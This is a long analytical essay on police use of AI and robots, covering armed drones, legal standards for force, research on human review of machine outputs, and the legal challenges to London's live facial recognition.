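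Under AB 481, police had to ask publicly for permission to arm robots, which the law does not forbid. The public request gave opponents something to campaign against. In ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate*, the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, recounts lobbying against the policy for months. Supporters of the policy were angry when the supervisors reversed their ruling. *SF Board of Supervisors Reverses Ruling On Police Using Robots* (Symon, 2022) quotes a critic who accused the supervisors of not caring whether officers' lives were at risk.

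### Axon's Taser drone and its ethics board

In 2022, Axon, the maker of Draft One, spent several weeks in conflict with its AI Ethics Board, a group of outside advisers, over a drone armed with a Taser. According to The Markup (2023), the board had studied the idea for more than a year and voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial. Police in the trial would have used the drone only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun.

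In May 2022 gunmen killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and 21 at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and link them to surveillance cameras. According to *Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone*, a drone would launch automatically when an AI-enabled microphone detected gunfire, but a human operator would decide whether to fire.

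Nine members resigned four days later. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they said they had "pleaded with the company to pull back" and that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them. They also thought the drone had no realistic chance of solving the problem of mass shootings. Axon paused the project. Police Magazine quoted its chief executive, Rick Smith, as saying the announcement was meant "to initiate a conversation". Barry Friedman, a law professor who had sat on the board, replied that Smith was "really just jumping over the head of the board", according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

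Axon had earlier followed the board's advice to keep facial recognition off its body cameras and to withdraw a tool for collecting social media data. But the members knew they were only advisers, and Axon had rejected some of their other recommendations. Axon announced the drone despite the board's vote, then paused because of the resignations and bad publicity. The members who resigned could not apply that pressure again, and they lost their early view of Axon's plans.

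Axon has since moved further into drones. The Markup reported that it bought a military drone maker. In November 2026, Axon announced a $1.2 billion deal to become the only distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S*). There is no public sign that Axon has revived the Taser drone.

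### Drones that arrive before officers

Many American police departments now send a camera drone to an emergency call ahead of officers. Software can fly the drone from its docking station to the address while an operator watches the video and can take over. In Oceanside, California, a trial halved response times for the most urgent calls, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026). Axon claims reductions of up to 65% among departments that use Skydio's system. These figures probably count the drone's arrival as a response. A drone's video can show officers whether a man is holding a gun or a phone, which may prevent a shooting, but the drone can't give first aid or make an arrest.

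Police drone systems can cover large areas, but they can also be expensive. The sheriff's office in Forsyth County, North Carolina, has three drone docking stations that the manufacturer says cover up to 200 square miles, according to DroneXL's *Forsyth County Sheriff Builds First U.S. A2Z AirDock Drone Network* (2026). *Calif. City Approves $4.5M Expansion of Police Drone Program* (2026) reported that Newport Beach, California, approved a $4.5 million expansion of its police drone program in September.

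Robots that patrol on the ground have had less success. In 2023 New York police tried an unarmed self-driving camera robot, the Knightscope K5, in the Times Square subway station and withdrew it after a few months. Singapore tested another unarmed robot, the wheeled Xavier, in 2021. It looked for minor offences such as smoking in prohibited places and alerted human officers.

New Orleans shows how easily a police department can change its own rules on weapons. Its 2024 drone manual banned armed drones. In April 2026 a police captain told the city council that none of the drones in the French Quarter were armed, and on 24 June the council voted 4 to 3 to pay for more drones. Around that time, the department published a new manual on its website, dated 21 June, that allowed armed drones with the police superintendent's written approval. 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document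 Allowing Weaponized Drones* reports that a local activist group noticed the change and began calling council members. The department had restored the ban by 1 July.

The department said that the June manual was only a draft and that it would not arm its drones. There is no evidence that the department ever armed them. But council members may have voted without knowing that police were considering a looser rule.

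### What the rules say about armed drones

A 2018 US federal rule prohibits drones that carry a "dangerous weapon". Matthew Guariglia, an analyst at EFF, told 404 Media that he didn't see how police could legally arm drones. However, the Federal Aviation Administration can authorise exceptions. The rule also defines a "dangerous weapon" as one that can readily cause death or serious injury, and police could argue that pepper spray can't. The agency regulates outdoor airspace, so the rule probably doesn't apply inside buildings.

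In 2015, North Dakota's legislature considered banning all weapons on police drones, but a lobby group secured an amendment that limited the ban to lethal weapons, according to The Verge Today's *Police in North Dakota can now use drones armed with tasers*. The law therefore did not ban Tasers, tear gas or rubber bullets.

EFF says whether American police arm their drones depends more on manufacturers' ethics than on laws. Skydio promised in 2020 not to put weapons on its drones. In June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said the company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming them. EFF concludes that Skydio will not restrict how customers use its drones. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond what Bry said, since he was answering a question about the military, but he also argued against drawing "bright lines" in general.

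Some schools have already installed drones that can use force. *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* (LaGrone, 2026) reports that Florida is the first state to fund and test them. At Deltona High School, remote pilots can send drones with sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel towards an attacker, according to *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026). Mithril Defense, the company behind the drones, aims for them to reach the attacker within 15 seconds. At least nine American schools were being equipped by July, according to *Some schools installing pepper-spraying drones to help stop active school shooters* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026).

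These pilots work for a company, not a police force, but they may have to decide whether to use force before any officer arrives. EFF objects that the demonstrations it has seen involve stationary mannequins in controlled conditions. It also warns that a gunman who shoots at a small drone could hit students fleeing behind it.

### Explosive drones in Haiti

Haiti has gone much further than the United States. Since March 2025 a government task force of police and private contractors has attacked gangs with explosive drones. The contractors work for Vectus Global, run by Erik Prince, the founder of the military contractor Blackwater. According to Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026), the pilots wear headsets that show the view from the drone until it explodes.

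Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 people killed in 141 operations up to 21 January 2026, an average of almost nine per operation. The dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to gangs. Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026) reproduces these figures along with several UN reports. In September 2025, drones aimed at a party attended by gang members killed between three and eight children nearby, depending on the count. The true number of civilian deaths may be much higher. Relatives and gang members told Il Post that the drones had killed hundreds of civilians.

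Haiti's government was facing gangs that controlled around 90% of the capital, by one UN estimate. The drones have forced gang leaders to keep moving and made it harder for them to attack in daylight, according to a March 2026 report by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime. The same report found that the drone campaign had not killed or captured any major leader, and that leaders had surrounded themselves with civilians to deter strikes. A cleric in the country told Il Post that drones had helped police take a strategic checkpoint near the capital.

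Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said that most of the drone strikes in Haiti were probably unlawful (UNOG Newsroom, *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Oral update*). The Republic reported that the task force has operated outside the oversight of Haiti's national police. A UN report found no sign of a judicial investigation and no way for victims to hold anyone accountable (IntelliNews, *Haiti violence kills over 5,500 in ten months, UN says*). Amnesty International has asked the authorities to say who is operating the drones and under what legal framework (*Haiti*). The strikes continued into late 2026, although they had recently slowed. A human pilot flies each drone, but that has not made it possible to find out who was responsible for a particular death.

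### How the law judges force

American courts ask whether an officer's use of force was reasonable. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that judges should take the viewpoint of a reasonable officer at the scene. They consider how serious the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether he was resisting or trying to escape. They must also take into account that officers often have to make split-second decisions.

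The law in England and Wales allows reasonable force to prevent crime, make an arrest, or defend oneself or someone else. A criminal court judges an officer by the facts as she honestly believed them to be, even if she was mistaken.

Suppose an officer called Reed confronts a man who pulls a dark object from his coat. She thinks it is a gun and shoots him, but it is a phone. A court may well excuse her, because she could have died if she had waited and it had been a gun.

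Suppose Reed sees the same man through the camera of an armed drone while she sits in a van several streets away. Nobody else is near him. If the object is a gun, the worst he can do at that moment is destroy the drone. Reed can't claim self-defence, and she has time to see what he is holding, so it would be hard to call a shot reasonable. If a bystander were standing next to him, Reed might still be justified in defending that person, even though she is in no danger herself.

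The same reasoning applies to Dallas. Any danger to the robot didn't matter, so the legal case for killing Johnson depended on the danger he posed to people. He had just killed five officers and could have shot others who tried to arrest him. Without the negotiation transcripts, it is harder to judge whether police could have avoided killing him by waiting longer.

A machine that fired by itself would have no honest belief for an English court to assess, and an American court would struggle to compare it with a reasonable officer. Judges would have to look at the people who built and deployed it. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that judges must consider the events leading up to a shooting as well as the moment of danger, so an American court could probably examine the decision to send the machine.

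The people who program a police robot to use force would make their choices in advance, without knowing the particular circumstances. They might program a drone to fire only when its software calculated a 99% probability that somebody was aiming a gun at another person. The person with the gun could be a plain-clothes officer making an arrest, or a homeowner holding a burglar until police arrive. A human officer can take such things into account and can refuse an unlawful order, while a machine can do either only as far as its designers have provided for it.

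### Whether distance makes police more careful

The best argument for police robots is that they can take risks in place of people. Police Magazine quoted Smith, Axon's chief executive, as arguing that a remote-controlled, non-lethal drone would be much safer than sending in "an armed human being". An officer who confronts an armed man in person may have to shoot to save her own life. If she sends a robot instead, she can keep talking to him, and the police lose only equipment if he attacks it.

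Guariglia expects distance to have the opposite effect. An officer now has to face another human being and draw a weapon. He thinks force would become "so much less emotionally and physically burdensome" if officers could use it by pressing a button. EFF also worries about mission creep, in which police get a weapon for rare emergencies and then use it for routine work.

Armed police robots are so rare that there is little evidence from ordinary policing to settle this. The deaths in Haiti support Guariglia's concern, but the campaign there resembles a war and has almost no oversight, so distance is only one possible explanation for the deaths. In Dallas the robot kept officers out of Johnson's range, yet police used it to end the standoff rather than to prolong it safely.

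Smith's argument also supports unarmed robots, which can enter a room and keep a suspect talking as well as armed ones can. The case for arming robots is strongest when people would die if police waited, as in a school shooting. The Florida drones are meant for such attacks, but they do not appear to have faced a real attacker yet.

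## Experiments on whether people can check what a machine tells them

Police keep a human operator at the controls of an armed robot, and almost every policy on police AI also relies on a person to check the machine. That person needs enough time to look properly, information from another source, the skill to recognise a mistake, and the authority to reject the machine's answer. The detective who compared Angela Lipps's photographs with the bank video had time and authority, but he mostly repeated the test the software had already done.

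Researchers have studied such reviewers for decades. Many of their results are discouraging, although some arrangements do help people catch errors.

### Comparing faces after the software has answered

Border officers supervise automatic gates that compare travellers' faces with their passport photographs. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann, 2018) reports three experiments on this kind of supervision. Volunteers saw pairs of faces already labelled as the same person or two different people, and most of the labels were right. In all three experiments, people made more mistakes when the label was wrong, even though they could see both faces.

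A face search makes the task harder because everyone it lists resembles the person in the picture. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White et al., 2015) tested people on lists produced by software that screens passport applications. Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the software daily did no better. Specialist facial examiners beat both groups by 20 percentage points. Some people can therefore do the task well, but practice alone doesn't seem to teach it.

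The way software presents its results can also sway experts. For *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Itiel Dror and colleagues inserted 3,680 computer-generated lists of possible matches into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners, varying where the true match appeared. The examiners were more likely to make false identifications near the top of the list, even when the right print was further down. A detective who reads a ranked list of faces could easily make the same mistake.

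Reviewers also get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

Suppose someone reviewing police AI misses errors at the same rates. If the machine is wrong in 50 of every 100 cases, the reviewer catches about 46 errors and lets three or four through. If it is wrong in one case in 100, she has a 70% chance of catching that error. The more accurate machine still does less harm overall, but its reviewer contributes very little, and she is less likely to catch the mistake when it wrongly accuses someone.

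### London's early live facial recognition trials

Fussey and Murray (2019), two academics at the University of Essex, watched real police officers check a machine's output. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* describes the last six of the force's ten trials of live facial recognition. Those six ran from June 2018 to February 2019. When the software reported a match, officers in a control room compared the two pictures and decided whether colleagues in the street should stop the person.

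The software produced 42 alerts that the researchers could analyse. Officers accepted 26 and rejected 16. Of the 26 people in the accepted alerts, officers lost four in the crowd and checked the identity of the other 22. Eight of those 22 were on the watchlist and 14 were not. The table gives the totals by location.

| Location | Alerts | Accepted | Rejected | People stopped | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
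| Stratford, two trials | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Soho, two trials | 14 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Romford, two trials | 23 | 15 | 8 | 13 | 6 |

In Stratford, officers accepted every alert, and all of them were wrong. Nobody rejected a match until midway through the third trial, when an officer noticed that the woman on the watchlist was much older than the person on camera. Officers then rejected alerts more often as they gained experience. At the early briefings, they had heard that an alert was never enough by itself, but also that the system was "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist.

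The officers had little time to check an alert. In Stratford, colleagues stood so close to the cameras that the person flagged reached them within seconds. When the radios failed, one officer left the van and chased a man on foot, and a review later found important differences between the two pictures. By contrast, one ten-hour trial produced a single, incorrect alert, which the officers accepted.

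There were also problems with who decided whether to stop someone. When officers in the van disagreed, their policy was to stop the person. In Romford, officers in the street received the alerts on handheld devices and sometimes acted before the control room had decided. Five plainclothes officers stopped a 14-year-old schoolboy this way and led him by the wrists into a side street. The control room later correctly rejected the match.

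But the control room was sometimes wrong to doubt the software. In Romford, it rejected a match, but officers in the street stopped the person anyway and the match proved correct. In Soho, officers were concluding that a man was probably too different in age when a colleague, who had already left the van, stopped him and found that he was wanted. If officers had not made those two stops, the police would have lost a quarter of their correct matches through review.

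The researchers' figures also suggest that a higher threshold would have worked better than the reviewers did. The threshold was 0.55, and all nine people wrongly stopped in Soho and Romford had scores of 0.60 or less, while six of the eight correct matches scored at least 0.61. A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine mistakes and lost two correct matches. This is hindsight based on 17 stops, so it doesn't establish the right threshold for other cameras, but it shows how much can depend on a choice made before any reviewer sees an alert.

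Thompson (2019) reports in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* that the Metropolitan Police attacked the findings. The headline figure comes from dividing the eight confirmed matches by all 42 alerts. This counts the four people lost in the crowd and the 16 whom officers rejected as errors, although nobody checked most of them. Among the people whom officers did check, almost two thirds were wrong matches. The trials are now old, and are better evidence of how officers review alerts than of how accurate today's software is.

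### Policies that depend on a reviewer

Lawmakers often answer worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) collected 41 laws, bills and official documents that do so. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stressed that officials could use discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

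Green thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody approve everything. Discretion helps only if people know when to use it, and studies have found that they often reject good advice and accept bad advice. American judges, for example, have frequently overruled software that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and have often been harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. And none of the policies defined what "meaningful" involvement is.

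The obvious remedies have also worked poorly. Green cites evidence that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Explaining how an algorithm reached its answer can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Agencies also tend to buy software because it outperforms their staff at some task, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes.

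Green's most important objection concerns blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the city's police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the companies behind the software also blamed the officers. Green argues that the chief and the companies bore more responsibility, because they chose to use a system that the chief himself said was wrong 96% of the time. A high error rate is less damning for software that only suggests leads, since most people on any list of candidates will be innocent, but a chief who knows that nearly every lead is wrong has good reason to make sure detectives check them.

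Green wants agencies to prove in experiments that people can oversee a particular system before they adopt it, and then to seek approval from the public or its elected representatives. He doesn't propose removing the reviewers, but his plan would shift the burden from the officer who uses the software to the leaders who buy it. It would delay useful tools, and some small departments could not afford the experiments unless a national body ran them.

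Human checks also affect whether people accept police AI. In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) brought together 30 police officers, community representatives and academics in Britain to assess 13 uses of AI. All three groups that returned an assessment of live facial recognition put it in the middle category, which meant police should use it only in specific circumstances and with rigorous checks. Their support therefore depends on those checks working.

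### Traffic cameras and review in bulk

Australian road cameras detect drivers who are holding phones or not wearing seat belts, and the checking of their pictures is one of the largest examples of human review in law enforcement. In Queensland, software discards the pictures that show no apparent offence. People review the rest, and the law requires an authorised officer to decide before a driver gets a fine, according to the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads' *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024).

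The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the numbers for 2024.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Assessments by the AI | 208.4 million |
| Assessments reviewed by the supplier's staff | 2.7 million |
| Potential offences reviewed by the state revenue office | 137,000 |
| Fines issued, including some later withdrawn | 114,000 |

The first figure is larger than the number of vehicles because the software can assess the same photograph for more than one offence. It flagged 1.3% of its assessments. The supplier's staff then rejected about 95% of those flags, and roughly 17% of the cases that reached the revenue office did not lead to a fine, so about one flag in 24 ended in a fine.

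The auditors do not give the number of reviewers, so the time available for each image depends on an assumption. Suppose that the supplier has ten reviewers and that each spends 1,500 hours a year looking at images:

10 × 1,500 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 2,700,000 images = 20 seconds per image

With five reviewers, each image would get ten seconds. That may be enough to see that a driver is holding a sandwich, but it leaves little time to identify a blurred object in somebody's lap. At the revenue office, two people review each case, which makes 274,000 reviews a year. If the office had only two full-time reviewers, they would have about 39 seconds per review.

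The same arithmetic explains why Queensland uses AI. If people spent 20 seconds on each of the 208.4 million assessments, the state would need about 770 reviewers.

Another Australian state, Victoria, has stricter checks. According to *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026), a report by the state's audit office (VAGO), one employee of the camera supplier first looks at each flagged image. If it seems to show an offence, and a team leader confirms that the camera was set up properly, two more employees examine it independently. A team leader settles any disagreement between them, and the police make the final decision. Of every 1,000 vehicles photographed between July 2023 and September 2025, the software sent 147 to human review, the reviewers sent seven to the police, and the police fined six drivers.

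VAGO concluded that the process worked as intended and reduced the risk of wrongful fines. It also found that the government did not verify some of the supplier's self-reported performance figures. The auditors could not tell whether the cameras were making the roads safer.

Reviewers of traffic pictures have several advantages over officers in a surveillance van. Most flags are false, so reviewers are used to rejecting them. The picture usually shows the whole offence, whereas a photograph of a face can't show where the person was on the day of a crime. Reviewers also don't have to decide before a suspect disappears into a crowd. If an image is unclear, for example because a wallet looks like a phone, they can reject it and lose only a possible fine. In Victoria the police also bear the cost and risk of going to court if a driver contests the fine, which gives them a reason to be careful.

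These reviewers can't catch the offences that the software misses, because it deletes those images without showing them to anyone. Somebody has to sample the discarded images to find these errors. Queensland's transport department runs weekly audits that compare the AI's results with human assessments. Victoria's government has also checked images from the cameras, but VAGO found that the government kept some for longer than privacy rules allowed. Checking what a machine discards requires keeping data about innocent people for a while, so the law has to allow it.

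### Language models and AI agents

A language model's answer is often harder to check than a photograph, because it comes with fluent reasons. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave people reasoning problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly. People with access to it were about 25 percentage points more accurate than people without a chatbot when its answer was right, and about 15 points less accurate when its answer was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not eliminate the effect.

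Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", the term that Jeffrey Vagle applied to the Lipps case. Their result also supports using AI, since a chatbot that is usually right will improve people's answers on average, but it is less reassuring for anyone the chatbot is wrong about. The volunteers were not police officers, but officers with far more relevant experience than the volunteers also missed many errors when they corrected AI-written reports for Carnegie Mellon researchers.

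AI agents give the supervisor more to check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising an agent weakens the abilities needed to supervise it. An agent may search several databases, choose what to read next, write a summary and then ask for permission to act. To judge that request properly, the supervisor would have to understand all the earlier steps. People who receive many such requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading them closely.

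Mitchell and colleagues draw on studies from other fields, mostly software development. In one, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed automatic tests. People who delegate a task can also lose, over time, the skill needed to notice when an agent has done it badly. The evidence for this loss is still fairly new, and none of these studies tested a police force.

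Data on how people use agents are a little more encouraging. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which may be a sensible use of their attention. However, police can't undo a raid on the wrong house the way a programmer can usually undo a bad change.

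### Changes that help reviewers

Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer can reduce automation bias. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of presenting AI advice on 199 people. Designs that made people think first, for instance by requiring an initial decision, led them to accept fewer wrong recommendations than designs that only explained the AI's answer. Police managers should expect complaints about such designs, because people liked the most effective ones least.

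Independent information helps too. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault had made some of the displayed risk scores incorrect. Staff were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the software. They could compare each score with the details of the allegation. This is one of the better results for human review, and it comes from real decisions rather than a laboratory.

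A second reviewer can catch mistakes if she doesn't know what the first one decided. Suppose that each reviewer wrongly accepts 5% of the pictures in which a driver is holding a wallet. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept the same picture only 0.25% of the time:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one picture in 400

Requiring two people to agree helps less if both make mistakes for the same reason. A wallet with a shiny edge might fool nearly everyone, and two officers comparing a suspect with a stranger who looks very similar may well agree on the wrong answer. Requiring agreement also lets more offenders go. If each reviewer independently recognises 90% of real offences, both will recognise only 81%. European Union law requires two people to confirm some biometric matches, and how much this helps will depend partly on whether the second person works independently.

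Planted test cases help people catch rare errors. Airport security systems insert false images of weapons into X-rays of luggage, which keeps screeners alert and shows managers who is missing them. Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found that several other attempts to make people more careful failed, but short practice sessions worked. In these sessions, targets were common and people learned at once whether they had been right. The benefit carried over to periods when targets were rare.

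The planted errors have to resemble real ones, unlike Axon's spy squirrels. In a police report, a planted claim that a suspect had "refused" medical help would show whether the officer had checked the draft against her memory. The software would have to remove the claim before anyone could file the report, because a planted falsehood that reached a prosecutor would be worse than no test.

Some changes would be to the software rather than the reviewer. It could show the candidates from a face search in random order, so that users don't favour the first, and it could flag uncertain results. In *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 investigators at a British agency who were struggling with huge amounts of data. One wanted a tool that flagged uncertain results, and another preferred a slower tool if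 it was more accurate. Such flags could let investigators spend their limited time on the doubtful cases, but only if the software's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

### What follows for police work

Police forces should test their reviewers as well as their software. A force could give detectives face searches with known answers, including some in which the culprit is not in the collection, and count how often they choose somebody anyway. The share of results that officers reject in ordinary work is a poor substitute for such a test, because a low share may mean either that the software is accurate or that officers are not checking the results. Officers can also reject correct matches, as they did in the Romford control room.

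The second check on a face match should also use different evidence. One officer could compare the faces while another, who hasn't seen the photographs, finds out where the candidate was at the time. For an AI-written report, the officer could first note in her own words who said what and who had a weapon. This would take up some of the time the software is meant to save, so it makes most sense for arrests and serious charges.

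A supervisor who handles 400 approval requests from AI agents in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, even without a break. It would be better for agents to ask for approval only before doing something that affects a person, such as contacting a suspect or adding a name to a watchlist, and to give the supervisor the underlying evidence as well as a summary. A police force that can't spare enough people for this should let its agents do less.

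Chief officers decide how many alerts a constable must judge, what she can see and whether anyone supports her when she rejects one. If she approves a false match, investigators should find out how many other alerts she had to review that day before deciding who was at fault.

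## Live facial recognition in London and the law that followed it

British chief officers have also largely decided whom police look for with live facial recognition and where they put the cameras. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) first tried the technology in August 2016, and the government did not announce detailed plans for a law governing it until November 2026. In the meantime, police worked under general laws on privacy, data protection and equality, and under policies they wrote themselves. Two court cases tested those policies.

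### From the first trials to the Bridges ruling

The Met held its first trial at the Notting Hill Carnival, a large street festival. Almost two years later, in a document dated July 2018, two Met officers set out the force's view of its legal position (Galopin and Nelson, *Live Facial Recognition, (LFR) MPS Legal Mandate*). The Essex researchers who watched the later trials doubted that this legal basis would survive a court challenge.

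The Met went ahead with regular use anyway. According to *MPS announces operational use of live facial recognition* (Thompson, 2020), it promised in January 2020 that each deployment would have its own watchlist of up to 2,500 people, mostly suspected of serious violence, gun and knife crime, or child sexual exploitation. It also said it would put the cameras where serious offenders were most likely to be.

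The first major legal challenge came from Wales. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said that South Wales Police had scanned his face while he was shopping in Cardiff in December 2017 and again at a protest in March 2018. He wasn't on a watchlist, but he argued that the scans interfered with his right to a private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

Police may interfere with that right only if they act "in accordance with the law" and proportionately. A published police policy can form part of that law, but the rules must be clear enough for people to foresee how police may use a power, and must stop officers from using it arbitrarily. On 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the South Wales rules failed this test in two ways.

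The rules did not properly limit who could be on a watchlist. They named some groups, such as people wanted on warrants, but also let the force add anyone it wanted intelligence about, which could mean almost anybody. The rules also did not properly limit where the cameras could go, and police did not need a reason to think that someone on the watchlist would be there.

The court also found that the force had not properly assessed the effect on people's privacy, or done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. But it rejected the argument that the two deployments were disproportionate. It did not say that police needed an act of Parliament, so they could fix the problems by writing better policies.

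### The stop of Shaun Thompson

On 23 February 2024 a live facial recognition system near London Bridge flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who volunteers with a group that supports young people affected by violence. Officers stopped him because the software had matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist. William Page of Birmingham Law School writes on the legal blog Inforrm that the brother was on bail, suspected of causing grievous bodily harm to Thompson.

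The officers questioned Thompson, asked him to prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The stop lasted about 30 minutes, according to SW Londoner, a local news site. Brothers often look alike, so proof of Thompson's name would have been much more useful than comparing the pictures again.

Thompson took the Met to court with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. According to the court's summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (High Court, 2026), they argued that the Met's policy left officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom to use live facial recognition. They did not argue that the technology was unlawful in principle. They relied on Article 8 and on the rights to free expression and peaceful assembly.

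The claim covered only the policy the Met adopted on 11 September 2024, more than six months after officers stopped Thompson. Even if he had won, the court would not have ruled on the policy that applied to his stop.

### Why the High Court found the policy clear enough

The 2024 policy allows live facial recognition for three purposes:

- at crime hotspots, or places where missing people are likely to be
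- in operations to protect major events and critical infrastructure
- where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be in a particular place

The claimants concentrated on crime hotspots, the most common use of live facial recognition. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment up to 16 October. Of its 295 entries, 280 are for crime hotspots, 15 are for events and none are for specific intelligence.

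The Met finds hotspots by dividing London into small hexagons and scoring each one on three years of crime data. A hexagon qualifies if its score is in the top 25% for its local command area. The force also uses what the policy calls "operational experience". The watchlist for a hotspot deployment can include five categories of people, defined by types of offence or court order. A senior officer must authorise each deployment after assessing whether it is proportionate, including whether it might discourage lawful protest.

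On 21 April 2026 two judges dismissed the claim. They held that the policy, unlike the South Wales rules, set clear limits on who could be listed and where the cameras could go. The claimants had argued that "operational experience" could mean anything an officer liked. The judges read it as the collective knowledge of the force, used alongside data, and called the system "a far cry from the 'hunch' or 'professional intuition' of an individual officer". They also rejected the argument that police could send cameras to any crowded place, because many busy areas don't qualify as hotspots and some quiet ones do.

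This convincingly answers the question the judges had to decide. A constable who wants to watch a particular street can't simply park a camera van there. But the policy limits the force less than it limits individual officers. The Met ranks hexagons against others nearby, so about a quarter of them will always qualify, even if crime falls everywhere.

### What the court did not decide

The claimants did not ask the court to decide whether the Met's use of live facial recognition was proportionate. The Court of Appeal had considered proportionality in the Bridges case, but only for two deployments. Neither case decided whether scanning millions of Londoners a year is proportionate.

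The High Court also did not decide whether the Met's use of live facial recognition was discriminatory. The judges said only that the concerns put to them did not make the policy unlawful. Public bodies in Britain have a duty to consider how their policies affect different racial groups, and Bridges won partly on that ground. Thompson and Carlo made no separate claim that the Met had breached this duty, which Page calls a missed opportunity.

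The judges refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the policy covered and how well the technology worked, because the case was about whether the rules were clear. They accepted that the Met might have used the same watchlist in two places, but said this concerned how police applied the policy. In 2026 the watchlists held between 14,874 and 18,800 people at every location, so the force does not appear to tailor them much. It can reasonably say that a wanted person might turn up anywhere in London, but the lists are now about seven times as long as the limit it announced in 2020.

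The judges called it "speculation" to ask how the policy might apply to permanent cameras. The Met had already piloted fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. Page argues that the force must amend the policy, which mainly addresses mobile deployments, before relying on permanent ones.

Thompson said that he intended to appeal. By early December 2026 there appeared to be no public report of an appeal hearing or ruling.

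### Two ways to count false alerts

The table compares the 12 months to September 2025 with the first nine and a half months of 2026. The earlier figures come from the Met's annual report, as described in the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* and Jacques (2025), *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*. The later figures are totals from the Met's list of deployments, in which the number of faces is an estimate and a few rows don't add up.

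| | September 2024 to September 2025 | 6 January to 16 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 203 | 295 |
| Faces scanned | Over 3 million | 4,646,590 |
| Alerts | 2,077 | 2,878 |
| False alerts | 10 | 17 |
| Arrests | 962 | 1,496 |

The 2026 figures give two very different false alert rates:

17 ÷ 4,646,590 faces = 0.0004%, or one false alert for every 273,000 faces

17 ÷ 2,878 alerts = 0.59%, or one false alert in every 169

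Police usually quote the error rate per face, which is the chance that the system will wrongly flag a given passer-by. This rate looks small partly because almost nobody who passes a camera is on the watchlist. If a system scanned a million people and flagged 100, all of them wrongly, its error rate per face would be only 0.01%.

Critics have preferred the rate per alert, which would be 100% in that example. An officer can use it to judge how far to trust an alert. According to SW Londoner, false alerts fell from 87.5% of all the Met's alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. A higher threshold probably helped. The Met used 0.64 throughout 2026, compared with 0.55 in the trials that the Essex researchers analysed. The software has also changed, so the scores may not be directly comparable.

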